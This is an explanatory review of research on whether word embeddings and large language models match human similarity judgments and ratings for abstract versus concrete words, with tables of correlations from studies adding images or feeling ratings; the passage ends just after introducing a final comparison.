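According to dual coding theory, people store concrete words such as "hammer" both as language and as images, but abstract words such as "justice" only as language. On this view, people learn "justice" from how others use the word. A program trained on enough text should then do at least as well on abstract words as on concrete ones, because it lacks only the images that people store for concrete words.

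The theory of embodied abstract semantics holds that people understand abstract words through feeling as well as language. They might understand "betrayal", for example, partly through how it feels to be betrayed. Other theories add social experience and awareness of one's own thoughts. If these theories are right, word embeddings learned from text alone should miss part of what abstract words mean, unless writers describe these experiences fully enough.

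Abstract words may also occur in more varied situations, so that a single list of numbers blurs their uses together. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2015), in *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model*, contrast concrete words with "freedom", which brings much more varied images to mind. They trained embeddings on text and pictures and measured how evenly the information in each embedding was spread over its numbers. Across 200 words, this spread was related to abstractness, with "meat" and "hope" at the two extremes.

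| Explanation | Text-only embeddings should do | What should improve agreement on abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| People learn abstract words from language | At least as well on abstract words as on concrete ones | More text, but not pictures or feelings |
| Abstract words depend on feeling and social experience | Worse on abstract words | Information about feelings |
| Abstract words occur in more varied contexts | Worse on abstract words, especially those with many uses | Separate embeddings for separate uses |

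These explanations are compatible, since people may learn "mercy" from both language and feeling, and studies of people support more than one of them. Danguecan and Buchanan measured how quickly people recognised 44 abstract and 44 concrete words in four tasks. The closeness of a word's neighbours in text affected recognition of the abstract words but did not reliably affect recognition of the concrete ones. This suggests that language matters more for abstract words.

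Brain scans give mixed evidence on how well word embeddings capture abstract words. *Learning Multimodal Word Representation via Dynamic Fusion Methods* (2018) describes a study in which researchers could identify concrete nouns from brain activity using either text or image data, but abstract nouns only using text. De Deyne and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which the main pattern of brain activity for abstract concepts was related to ratings of experience, most strongly valence, and not to word embeddings.

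A more direct test of the explanations is to add information to an embedding and see which words improve.

### Adding pictures

Pictures should help models with concrete words on almost any theory. They could also help indirectly with abstract words, because "academia" occurs near "professor" and "flight" near "airplane". What a model learns from pictures of professors and airplanes might carry over to the abstract words.

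In most studies, adding images does not improve embeddings of abstract words. Beinborn, Botschen and Gurevych (2018), in their survey *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing*, report that images improved embeddings of concrete words but had little or no effect on abstract ones. In *Investigating Inner Properties of Multimodal Representation and Semantic Compositionality* (2017), embeddings of abstract words that combined text and images did worse than text alone on most of the properties tested.

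Picturebook, a method that Kiros and colleagues published in 2018, is a clear example. It runs an image search for each word and turns the top results into a list of numbers. This works well for "apple", but a search for "justice" may return statues and courtrooms. Shahmohammadi and colleagues compared Picturebook with GloVe and with their own method on SimLex-999:

| SimLex-999 pairs | GloVe | Picturebook | GloVe and Picturebook | GloVe adjusted by Shahmohammadi and colleagues |
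|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstract quarter | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Most concrete quarter | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Adjectives | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Nouns | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Verbs | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Adding Picturebook to GloVe raised the score on the most concrete pairs from 0.40 to 0.57 but lowered it on the most abstract pairs from 0.43 to 0.37. The method in the last column raised both scores.

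Shahmohammadi and colleagues use about 118,000 photographs, each with five captions, rather than a separate picture for each word. They multiply the GloVe embedding of each caption word by a table of numbers to produce a new embedding. A neural network takes a caption's new embeddings in order and predicts the photograph, and training adjusts the table and the network to improve the predictions. They train the table on the 10,000 most frequent caption words and then apply it to the whole vocabulary, including abstract words that captions seldom contain.

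The captions and photographs may have improved the scores on abstract pairs by correcting a general fault of the embedding, which affected concrete and abstract words alike, rather than by giving words like "justice" visual content. GloVe tends to treat words that occur together as similar. Before the adjustment, "many" was among the nearest neighbours of "people". The adjustment moved such words apart and brought words with similar meanings together, which raises scores on SimLex-999. GloVe's score on the whole of SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.53, but its score on a list that measures relatedness rose only from 0.72 to 0.73.

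The photographs seem to matter, not only the captions. Shahmohammadi, Lensch and Baayen also trained a version of GloVe on the captions alone in an earlier version of this work, *Learning Zero-Shot Multifaceted Visually Grounded Word Embeddings via Multi-Task Training* (2021). It scored 0.43 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.41 for the original GloVe and 0.52 for the version that used photographs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the version with photographs was also trained on more tasks.

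How much an embedding gains depends on the embedding and on how strongly the photographs influence it. The later method raised the SimLex-999 score of fastText, an embedding that also uses parts of words, only from 0.47 to 0.50. When Shahmohammadi and colleagues replaced the single table with a more flexible network, so that photographs could change GloVe more, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on the most concrete pairs but fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on the most abstract ones. The abstract pairs thus lost part of what they had gained from the smaller adjustments.

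Beinborn and colleagues found that image data captured similarity better for pairs of verbs that involve the body, such as "fall" and "dive", than for pairs that don't, such as "know" and "decide". They had only 135 bodily and 81 non-bodily pairs, and images for just some of these. Even easily pictured verbs can be difficult. The researchers point out that a photograph of an adult drinking beer has little in common with one of a zebra drinking water.

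Later models that read whole sentences have a similar limit. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises a 2021 comparison by Pezzelle and colleagues of models trained on text alone, such as BERT, and models trained on text and images. The models trained with images did not generally match people's similarity ratings better, and the text-only models did better on abstract nouns.

### Adding feelings

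De Deyne and colleagues tested pictures and feelings in one study, starting from word2vec embeddings trained on 2.16 billion words of subtitles, fiction, web pages and other text. They represented pictures by the output of an image-recognition network, averaged over photographs of each object. They represented feelings by only nine numbers per word, from published ratings of valence, arousal (how calming or exciting a word is) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel).

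De Deyne and colleagues also built a model from word associations rather than running text. More than 88,000 people had each given three responses to each of 14 to 18 cue words. One person might answer "miracle" with "magic", "religion" and "Jesus". In this model, two words are similar if they lead to the same responses, either directly or through a chain of other words. De Deyne and colleagues expected these associations to reflect what people see and feel as well as what they read.

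In the first experiment, 40 people judged 100 sets of three concrete words and another 40 judged 100 sets of three abstract words, choosing the two most related words in each set. All three words came from the same category, as in "falcon", "flamingo" and "penguin" or "bliss", "madness" and "paranoia". This makes the task harder than most similarity lists, because a model can't pick the related pair by category alone. The human choices were about equally reliable for concrete words (0.92) and abstract words (0.90).

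Word2vec matched people's choices almost equally well for concrete and abstract words, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.62 (0.67 and 0.65 after correcting for reliability). If people learned abstract words only from language, models trained on text should have an advantage on those words, but De Deyne and colleagues conclude that their results do not support this prediction. They also did not find the large drop on abstract words that one would expect from the claim that embeddings match people less well on them.

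When De Deyne and colleagues added pictures, the score on concrete words rose from 0.64 to 0.75. The pictures came from ImageNet, a photograph collection that has none for the abstract words. Adding feelings raised the score on abstract words from 0.62 to 0.74, but on concrete words only from 0.64 to 0.68. They then repeated the test on the abstract pairs of three published lists, including MTURK-771, which contains nouns scored for relatedness. They counted a pair as abstract if its words averaged below 3.5 on the five-point concreteness scale.

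| Words | Text | Feelings | Text and feelings | Associations | Associations and feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete sets of three | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Abstract sets of three | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SimLex-999, abstract pairs | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| SimVerb-3500, abstract pairs | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| MTURK-771, abstract pairs | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

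On the abstract pairs of SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, nine ratings of feeling matched people better than word2vec's 400 numbers. De Deyne and colleagues write that this happened in both of their experiments, but word2vec did better on the sets of three (0.62 to 0.51). The ratings of feeling added very little on MTURK-771, perhaps because its words are mostly neutral. About 92% of them fall in the middle half of the valence range, compared with 65% for SimLex-999 and 45% for SimVerb-3500. Ratings of feeling are probably more useful for telling "mercy" from "cruelty" than for telling "method" from "theory".

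More text did not have the same effect. De Deyne and colleagues compared versions of GloVe trained on 6 billion and 840 billion words. In the sets of three, the larger version did better on concrete words but not on abstract ones, and word2vec, trained on far less text than either, beat both on abstract words. Adding information about feelings improved both versions of GloVe on abstract words by about 0.17. This suggests that embeddings of this kind need more than additional text to match people on abstract words.

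The associations were the best match overall, and adding pictures or feelings to them changed little. Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Lexical Norms*, also found that word associations predict people's ratings of words well, including ratings of valence and concreteness. But associations are themselves human responses, so their high score shows only that one sample of people can predict another. They are a useful benchmark for how much an embedding misses. On abstract verbs, associations scored 0.65 and text scored 0.28, so word2vec's similarities missed most of what people agree on about these verbs.

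Word embeddings also match people less well on concrete words when the words are close in meaning. De Deyne and colleagues tested word2vec on a list of nouns for objects and animals, where it scored 0.73. That list includes easy comparisons between categories, such as "dove" and "butterfly". On the 1,086 pairs within a category, such as "dove" and "pigeon", the score fell to 0.46, and adding pictures raised it to 0.61. A high score on objects may therefore come largely from easy comparisons, and comparing it with a score on closely related abstract words would exaggerate the difference between concrete and abstract words.

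### What the gain from feelings means

De Deyne and colleagues take their results as support for the view that feeling is part of what abstract words mean, and as evidence that text embeddings lack it. The first conclusion fits the data well, since adding information about feelings improved the match with people much more for abstract words than for concrete ones. They chose the weighting of text and feelings that best matched the same human judgments, which somewhat inflates the combined scores, but tuning a single weight is unlikely to produce gains as large as 0.21.

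The second conclusion is less certain, because an embedding can contain information, such as concreteness, that its cosines barely reflect. Shahmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict concreteness from GloVe embeddings, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.85. The same could be true of valence, since a cosine combines hundreds of numbers and a difference in valence may affect only a few of them. Xu and colleagues' results showed that large language models trained on text closely match people's valence ratings, so text must contain much of this information. Adding nine ratings to word2vec may have helped mainly by giving valence more weight.

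Opposites could also explain part of the gain. Words such as "good" and "evil" occur in similar contexts, so embeddings tend to place them close together, but raters following the SimLex instructions give them low similarity scores. Adding valence ratings separates such words. To measure this effect, researchers could remove the opposites from SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 and add the ratings again. If the gain remained, the ratings would also be helping with finer distinctions, such as the one between "envy" and "resentment".

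The explanation from varied contexts has been tested less directly. The decline on verbs with many senses fits it, but having many senses is different from being abstract. "Run" has dozens of senses and is easy to picture, while "gratitude" is abstract and has few. GloVe's flat scores across SimLex-999 also suggest that blurring does not affect abstract words much more than concrete ones. A stronger test would compare abstract and concrete words with equally many senses, using models that give a word a different list of numbers in each sentence. If varied contexts are the problem, these models should improve most on the abstract words.

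## Can a high score on a mixed word list come from telling concrete words from abstract ones?

A model can score very well on a list of concrete and abstract words mainly by keeping the two kinds apart, so that "hammer" is far from "justice", even if it gets every comparison between abstract words wrong. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by removing concreteness from the embeddings of five models and measuring their agreement with people again.

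### A worked example

Three concrete words (hammer, saw, nail) and three abstract ones (justice, mercy, revenge) make 15 pairs. Suppose people's ratings rank these pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (15), and a model gives the same ranking except that it reverses the order of the three abstract pairs.

| Pairs | People's ranks | Model's ranks | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs of tools | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
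| justice–mercy | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| justice–revenge | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| mercy–revenge | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Nine pairs of a tool and an abstract word | 7 to 15 | 7 to 15 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation over all 15 pairs is 1 − 6 × 8 / (15 × 224) = 0.986. Over the three abstract pairs it is 1 − 6 × 8 / (3 × 8) = −1, the worst possible score. The model ranks mercy and revenge as the closest of the three pairs, while people rank them as the furthest apart, but this reversal barely affects the overall score.

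Even a much cruder model's distances would correlate with people's judgments at 0.85 if it gave one distance to all six pairs of the same kind and a larger distance to all nine mixed pairs.

The effect grows with the range of concreteness in the list. Suppose that a share *s* of the variation in distances, for people and model alike, comes from the difference between concrete and abstract words, and that the two match perfectly on this part. If they correlate at *w* on the rest, then:

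overall correlation = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

A list of only abstract words (*s* = 0) gives a correlation of 0.2 when *w* = 0.2. If the researcher adds enough concrete words to bring *s* to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, although the model is no better at comparing abstract words.

Other broad divisions can have the same effect in real data. In *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure*, Zemla, Linehan and Lohnas (2026) had people study lists of 15 nouns from three categories, such as vegetables, vehicles and musical instruments, and then recall them in any order. They estimated the similarity of two words from how close together people recalled them, adjusting for the words' positions in the list, and compared these estimates with word2vec.

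| Pairs | Words studied in random order | Words studied grouped by category |
|---|---|---|
| All 210 pairs | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 60 pairs within a category | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 150 pairs across categories | −0.02 | −0.13 |

The overall correlation of 0.80 is far higher than the correlation in either group of pairs, so much of it must come from the difference between the groups. Zemla and colleagues instead attribute the overall correlations to the pairs within a category. Noise partly explains the low scores for pairs across categories, where estimates from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.32 and 0.18.

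Broad categories can also account for most of what people report about objects. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* found that a model made only of category labels explained people's similarity judgments almost fully. Language models tend to do better on such categories than on distinctions within them. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The models' groupings broadly matched the human categories. However, people also rate some items as more typical of their category than others, such as a robin over a penguin among birds. For most models, these ratings correlated at less than 0.2 with how close the item was to its category name.

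### How much of a real score is concreteness?

Iaia and colleagues sorted 811 German nouns into clusters by their fastText embeddings and chose 40 from a single cluster. The words were therefore fairly close in meaning but ranged from concrete to abstract. They also varied in frequency and were five to nine letters long.

Forty German speakers judged the 9,880 possible triplets from a list of 40 words, picking the odd one out, and later rated how concrete each word was. The researchers used the choices to calculate a distance between the words in each of the 780 possible pairs, then compared these distances with those from five models using representational similarity analysis.

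| Model | Correlation with people's distances | Correlation with differences in concreteness | Correlation expected if people and model shared only concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

People relied heavily on concreteness. Their distances between words correlated at 0.53 with differences in rated concreteness, after the researchers controlled for word frequency, length and spelling. A model that used only these concreteness ratings would therefore have matched people's choices about as well as word2vec did.

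The task probably encouraged people to separate concrete words from abstract ones. If half the words were concrete and half abstract, 7,600 of the 9,880 triplets would contain both kinds. In those triplets, people could easily answer by dropping the word that differed in kind from the other two, even though nobody had told them to consider concreteness.

Iaia and colleagues used ridge regression, a method of fitting straight lines that discourages steep slopes, to remove concreteness from a model. They predicted the number at each position in a word's embedding from the word's concreteness, then subtracted the prediction and kept the remainder.

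Suppose the number in one position tends to rise by 0.1 for each point of concreteness. A word with a concreteness of 8 and the number 0.9 is left with 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A word with a concreteness of 2 and the number 0.3 is left with 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The results are the same because the words differed in this position only because of concreteness. The researchers did this subtraction for every position, recalculated the distances and compared them with people's again. They repeated the procedure for word frequency, word length, and how closely a word's spelling resembles that of other words.

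| Feature removed | Models whose agreement fell reliably | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | All five | 26% for word2vec; about 19% on average for the other four |
| Word frequency | BERT large | Less than 7.6% |
| Word length | word2vec | Less than 7.6% |
| Similarity in spelling | BERT base and BERT large | Less than 7.6% |

A fall of 26% takes word2vec's correlation with people from 0.53 to about 0.39, so most of the agreement remained. The last column of the first table allows a rough check. If concreteness were the only thing people and word2vec shared, their distances would correlate at about 0.53 × 0.29 = 0.15, which is 29% of the actual 0.53.

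Concreteness therefore raised the scores on this list considerably but did not produce most of the agreement. The method could underestimate the effect of concreteness, because it removes only the part of an embedding that varies linearly with it. It could also overestimate the effect by removing other information correlated with concreteness, such as the stronger feelings that abstract words tend to evoke.

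The remaining 0.39 also covers all 780 pairs. If half the words were concrete and half abstract, only 190 pairs would contain two abstract words. The model could have done badly on those pairs and still kept most of its score.

### Do people and models share only concreteness?

Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but represent features such as word frequency differently. Their data support the convergence on concreteness, but it mattered much more to people's distances (0.53) than to those of any model (at most 0.30). In a further analysis of the same experiment, *Concreteness is inherent to human and language model word meaning*, Wiebers, Iaia and colleagues used fastText to predict people's distances and found that adding concreteness improved the prediction. Adding it would have made little difference if fastText already gave concreteness as much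 weight as people do.

The results provide much less evidence about what else people and models share. Frequency, length and spelling are not aspects of meaning, and few people would pick the odd one out by its length. Word length could also have little effect because the researchers had kept it within a narrow range. As a further control, they tested three aspects of meaning: valence, arousal and how easily a word brings an image to mind. Removing any of these lowered agreement less than removing concreteness. But they did not test other aspects, such as whether a word concerns time, social life or morality, and any of these could matter more among abstract words.

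The choice of words also made concreteness matter more. The researchers took all 40 from one cluster, which reduced differences in topic, but deliberately kept differences in concreteness large. On a list of animals, removing concreteness would probably change the result very little, though removing size or fierceness might change it a lot.

The concreteness scores are also somewhat circular, because they were calculated from the embeddings of word2vec, one of the models being tested. Iaia and colleagues took them from Köper and Schulte im Walde (2016). *Automatically Generated Affective Norms of Abstractness, Arousal, Imageability and Valence* gave a word a high score if it was similar to a set of concrete example words and dissimilar to a set of abstract ones. Peculiarities of word2vec may have carried over into the scores, which could help explain why word2vec's agreement fell most. The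 circularity is unlikely to explain the whole drop in agreement, since the scores correlated at 0.86 with the participants' own ratings and agreement also fell for BERT and GPT-2.

### Newer models

BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and their embeddings in this experiment came from the input layer, before any further processing. GPT-2's correlation of 0.14 is therefore a poor guide to later models, or even to GPT-2's own later layers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 newer models on 2,539 triplets, in which people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Agreement with people generally rose until the later layers. At their best layer, models trained to follow instructions matched the majority's choice on 77% to 82% of triplets, compared with 82% for an average person.

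Not every kind of agreement improves in later layers, though. In the models that Shani and colleagues tested, the layers that best sorted items into categories matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest score on a mixed list may therefore be picking the layer that best separates broad categories.

Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, that newer models also contain information about concreteness. They found the units in two models that contributed most to predicting concreteness and switched them off. In Gemma2-9B-IT, the correlation between the model's and people's concreteness ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.19, compared with 0.42 when they switched off random units. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the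 correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 for random units. Switching off the concreteness units also made both models slightly worse at predicting activity in the angular gyrus, a brain region involved in processing meaning. The experiment did not test whether the models separate abstract words such as "justice" and "mercy" as people do.

Training on pictures seems to strengthen the division between concrete and abstract words. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared text-only Llama models with versions that had also learned from images, testing both on text alone. When the larger models rated words for concreteness, the vision model's ratings were somewhat closer overall to the human ratings in the Brysbaert norms. They were also reliably closer for concrete words than for abstract ones, while the text-only model showed no reliable trend.

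Roy and colleagues also sorted words into five levels of concreteness and measured how spread out each level was on a two-dimensional map of the model's embeddings. Words at the same level lay closer together in the vision models. The researchers write that the change was largest for the most concrete words, but in their figures it was slightly larger for the most abstract. In the smaller pair of models, the spread fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for the most abstract words and from 0.76 to 0.66 for the most concrete.

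Tighter clusters are not necessarily better for abstract words. If "justice", "method" and "hope" all move closer together, the model separates abstract words from concrete ones more cleanly, but the abstract words may become harder to tell apart. The study covers only one family of models and does not control for word frequency. The vision models also had additional training, so pictures may not be the only cause of the differences.

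### Scores within the abstract words

A study that claims agreement on abstract words needs to report the correlation for pairs in which both words are abstract, not just for the whole list. It also needs the same figure for concrete pairs and a human ceiling for each group. Correlations usually fall when the words in a list are more alike, so a drop from 0.6 on the whole list to 0.4 on the abstract pairs doesn't by itself show that a model handles abstract words badly. The correlation for concrete pairs might drop by the same amount.

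De Deyne and colleagues tested word2vec on three-word sets that never mixed concrete and abstract words. It did almost as well on the abstract sets as on the concrete ones. It can't have done so by telling the two kinds apart, so embeddings capture some of the finer distinctions people make between abstract words.

A low score within the abstract words would be harder to interpret if it came only from distances between embeddings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to report two features of their input, one harder than the other. Distances between the networks' internal representations could reflect one feature much more than the other, even though training required both. Similarly, a language model might be able to distinguish "mercy" from "pity" even if the difference barely affects the cosine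 similarity between their embeddings.

Researchers can check this by asking the model to choose, but small models often answer badly even when their embeddings match people's judgments well. In tests by Linhardt and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model agreed with the majority of people on 80% of triplets when the researchers used its embeddings, but on only 44% when they asked it directly. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, both figures were 79%.

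## Do large language models rate abstract words as people do?

When researchers give large language models the same rating instructions as people, the models' ratings mostly match people's about as closely for abstract words as for concrete ones. Agreement depends more on which quality is being rated. It is close for how pleasant a word is, weaker for how exciting it is, and often poor for how much it involves moving the body. The main contrary evidence is a study of nine models that found weaker agreement on abstract concepts.

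### Agreement by dimension

Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro rate words on 18 dimensions. Seven of the dimensions come from the Glasgow Norms: valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness, imageability (how easy a word's meaning is to imagine), size, and how masculine or feminine the meaning is. The other eleven are the senses and body parts of the Lancaster Norms. The researchers asked how strongly human beings experience a word through the body, because asking the models about their own experience produced replies that they had no body. Each model rated the words four times, and the researchers averaged the results.

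All four models agreed with people more closely on the Glasgow dimensions than on the Lancaster ones. In a comparison of the distances between words, the OpenAI models agreed with people only slightly less on the senses than on the Glasgow dimensions, but much less on the body parts. The Google models agreed with people about equally poorly on the senses and the body parts.

Xu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with older norms to check that these results did not depend on one set of human ratings. The last column of this table gives the correlation between the two sets.

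| Dimension | GPT-4 and the first norms | GPT-4 and the older norms | People in the two sets of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Dominance | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Touch | 0.76 | 0.88 (grasping) | 0.55 |
| Hand and arm | 0.66 | 0.88 (grasping) | 0.55 |

GPT-4's scores on arousal and dominance are lower than its score on valence, but the two sets of human ratings don't match each other well on these dimensions either. A model that perfectly reproduced one set of arousal ratings would score only 0.62 on the other. GPT-4 also scored low for hands and arms, although it reached 0.88 on ratings of how people grasp objects. Its ratings seem to reflect what people do with their hands, but they differ from people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word through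 the hand or arm.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model's ratings resemble one person's less than two people's ratings resemble each other, which is a more lenient test than the human ceiling. They found no evidence of this for GPT-4 on any of the seven Glasgow dimensions, and none on four of the six senses or two of the five body parts.

Later studies found similar strengths and weaknesses. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, tested 390 words with newer models, including GPT-4o. For the more advanced models, about half the correlations with people's ratings were above 0.9. Agreement was weakest on arousal, dominance and humour. Kello and colleagues suspect that the instructions were ambiguous, since the question about dominance, for example, did not make clear who or what was in control. Agreement did tend to be lower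 on dimensions where people's ratings of the same word varied more (a correlation of −0.32). *Machine individuality* (2026) describes ratings of funniness as only weakly related to valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness, so humour may also be hard to infer from a word's other qualities.

The weakness on arousal does not appear in every study. Conde, González and colleagues (2025) found in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* that models generally agreed with the Glasgow Norms more closely on arousal than on dominance or gender.

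How researchers collect the ratings also affects the correlations. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) had reported correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.8 with GPT-4. Trott presented each word once, on its own, whereas Kello and colleagues presented each word in ten random lists and averaged the ratings. The two studies also used different words, so averaging may explain only part of the difference.

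### Why newer models do better on the senses

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on 751 English nouns that people had rated on 14 dimensions for a 2017 study by Troche, Crutch and Reilly. Raters scored, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Emotion, polarity (positive or negative feeling), morality and thought make up the "internal" group of dimensions. The morality scale measures how strongly a word relates to morality, not whether it is good or bad, so "charity" and "murder" could both score 7.

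The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87. The same 21 models match people much less closely when they list a word's properties freely. This table gives results for seven of the models. "Magnitude" covers space, quantity and time.

| Model | Average | Senses | Self-motion | Internal | Social | Magnitude |
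|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

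The six models with the highest averages agree with people more closely on the senses (0.84 to 0.89) than on the internal dimensions (0.73 to 0.79). This seems to reverse the earlier result of Xu and colleagues, who found weaker agreement on the senses. The change could be due to improvement in the models, a difference between the norms, or the mixture of concrete and abstract words in the list.

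In both the Gemma and Llama 3.1 models, the gap between agreement on the internal dimensions and agreement on the senses is smaller in the largest model than in the smallest. The three Gemma models in the table have 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smallest does far better on the internal dimensions than on the senses, and the largest does almost equally well on both. In Llama 3.1, agreement on the senses rises from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion, while agreement on the internal dimensions barely changes (0.74 to 0.75). The nouns and the human ratings are the same for every model, so neither can explain these gains.

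But the norms also differ in ways that affect the order. Xu and colleagues' non-sensory group includes concreteness and imageability, which have a lot to do with perception and on which GPT-4 scored above 0.9. Chlapanis and colleagues' internal group has no such dimensions. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people more closely on touch (0.76) than on arousal (0.64) or dominance (0.63), so that study did not show that models do better on feelings in general than on the senses.

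The Lancaster questions may also be harder. They ask how strongly people experience something through each of six senses, including sensation from inside the body, which Troche's list leaves out. Kello and colleagues found that GPT-4o still agreed with people less on the Lancaster dimensions than on the Glasgow ones, although the two tests used different words. Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, also reports that models have difficulty matching the Lancaster ratings. Testing the 2026 models on the Lancaster Norms would show how much of the reversal comes from the choice of norms.

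Mixing abstract and concrete words raises sensory scores but probably doesn't explain the reversal. A model can achieve much of its agreement with people on "visual form" just by rating objects high and everything else low. When Chlapanis and colleagues kept only the more abstract half of the nouns, most of the drop in agreement came from individual sensory dimensions. But Xu and colleagues' words also ranged from very abstract to very concrete, so their sensory scores should have benefited in the same way.

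Newer and larger models have not improved as consistently on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches only 0.12 on self-motion, far below the much smaller Gemma 3 12B (0.69). Gemini may be answering a different question, for instance whether a thing moves by itself instead of whether the word relates to moving one's own body. Weaker knowledge of movement is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Self-motion is the only dimension in this group, so one such misunderstanding can lower the whole group's score sharply.

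### Did pictures help?

Training on pictures might explain why some models are better at sensory ratings. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had only learned from text. Xu and colleagues measured how visual each of the 18 dimensions is by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings of how strongly they use sight to experience what the same words refer to. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.01 for taste. They then calculated how much agreement with people rose on each dimension from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

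From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores improved more on the more visual dimensions, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in the gains. From PaLM 2 to Gemini, it accounted for about 26%. GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-3.5 on arousal and dominance, although GPT-3.5 had plenty of room to improve on both (0.64 and 0.62). The smaller gains on less visual dimensions therefore weren't only because GPT-3.5 already scored high, as it did on valence (0.90).

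The weakness of this analysis is that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably differ in much more than pictures. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two pairs of more closely related models:

| Model | Trained on | Senses | Average of all 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Text | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Text and pictures | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | Text | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Text and pictures | 0.19 | 0.46 |

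The text-only model did better in both pairs. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so these results don't show that training on pictures makes a model worse. But a fairly small model can match people's sensory ratings closely without training on pictures, so size may explain part of what Xu and colleagues attributed to pictures.

### Abstract words compared with concrete words

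To compare words rather than dimensions, Xu and colleagues sorted the words by concreteness, divided them into groups of 100, and calculated each model's agreement with people within each group. The words in a group are about equally concrete, so a model can't score well just by telling concrete words from abstract ones.

They then estimated how agreement changed from the abstract groups to the concrete ones, and found practically no change. The slope was −0.00 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.02) in units of Fisher's *z*, a transformation that stretches out high correlations. I assume that the slope is the change per point on the seven-point concreteness scale. A correlation of 0.60 for very abstract words corresponds to a *z* of 0.69. Five points further up the scale, *z* would then be between 0.69 − 0.15 = 0.54 and 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.50 and 0.66.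 The data therefore rule out a large advantage for concrete words, but not a small one.

This slope is an average over many dimensions, and Xu and colleagues saw signs that it varied among them. On the sensory dimensions, models may agree with people more closely about concrete words. This would make sense, since people can easily rate how strongly they smell a flower but would struggle to answer the same question about justice. The human ratings may also be noisier in the abstract groups, which would hide a small advantage for abstract words.

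Chlapanis and colleagues provide a second comparison, which does include human ceilings. All scores are averages over the 21 models.

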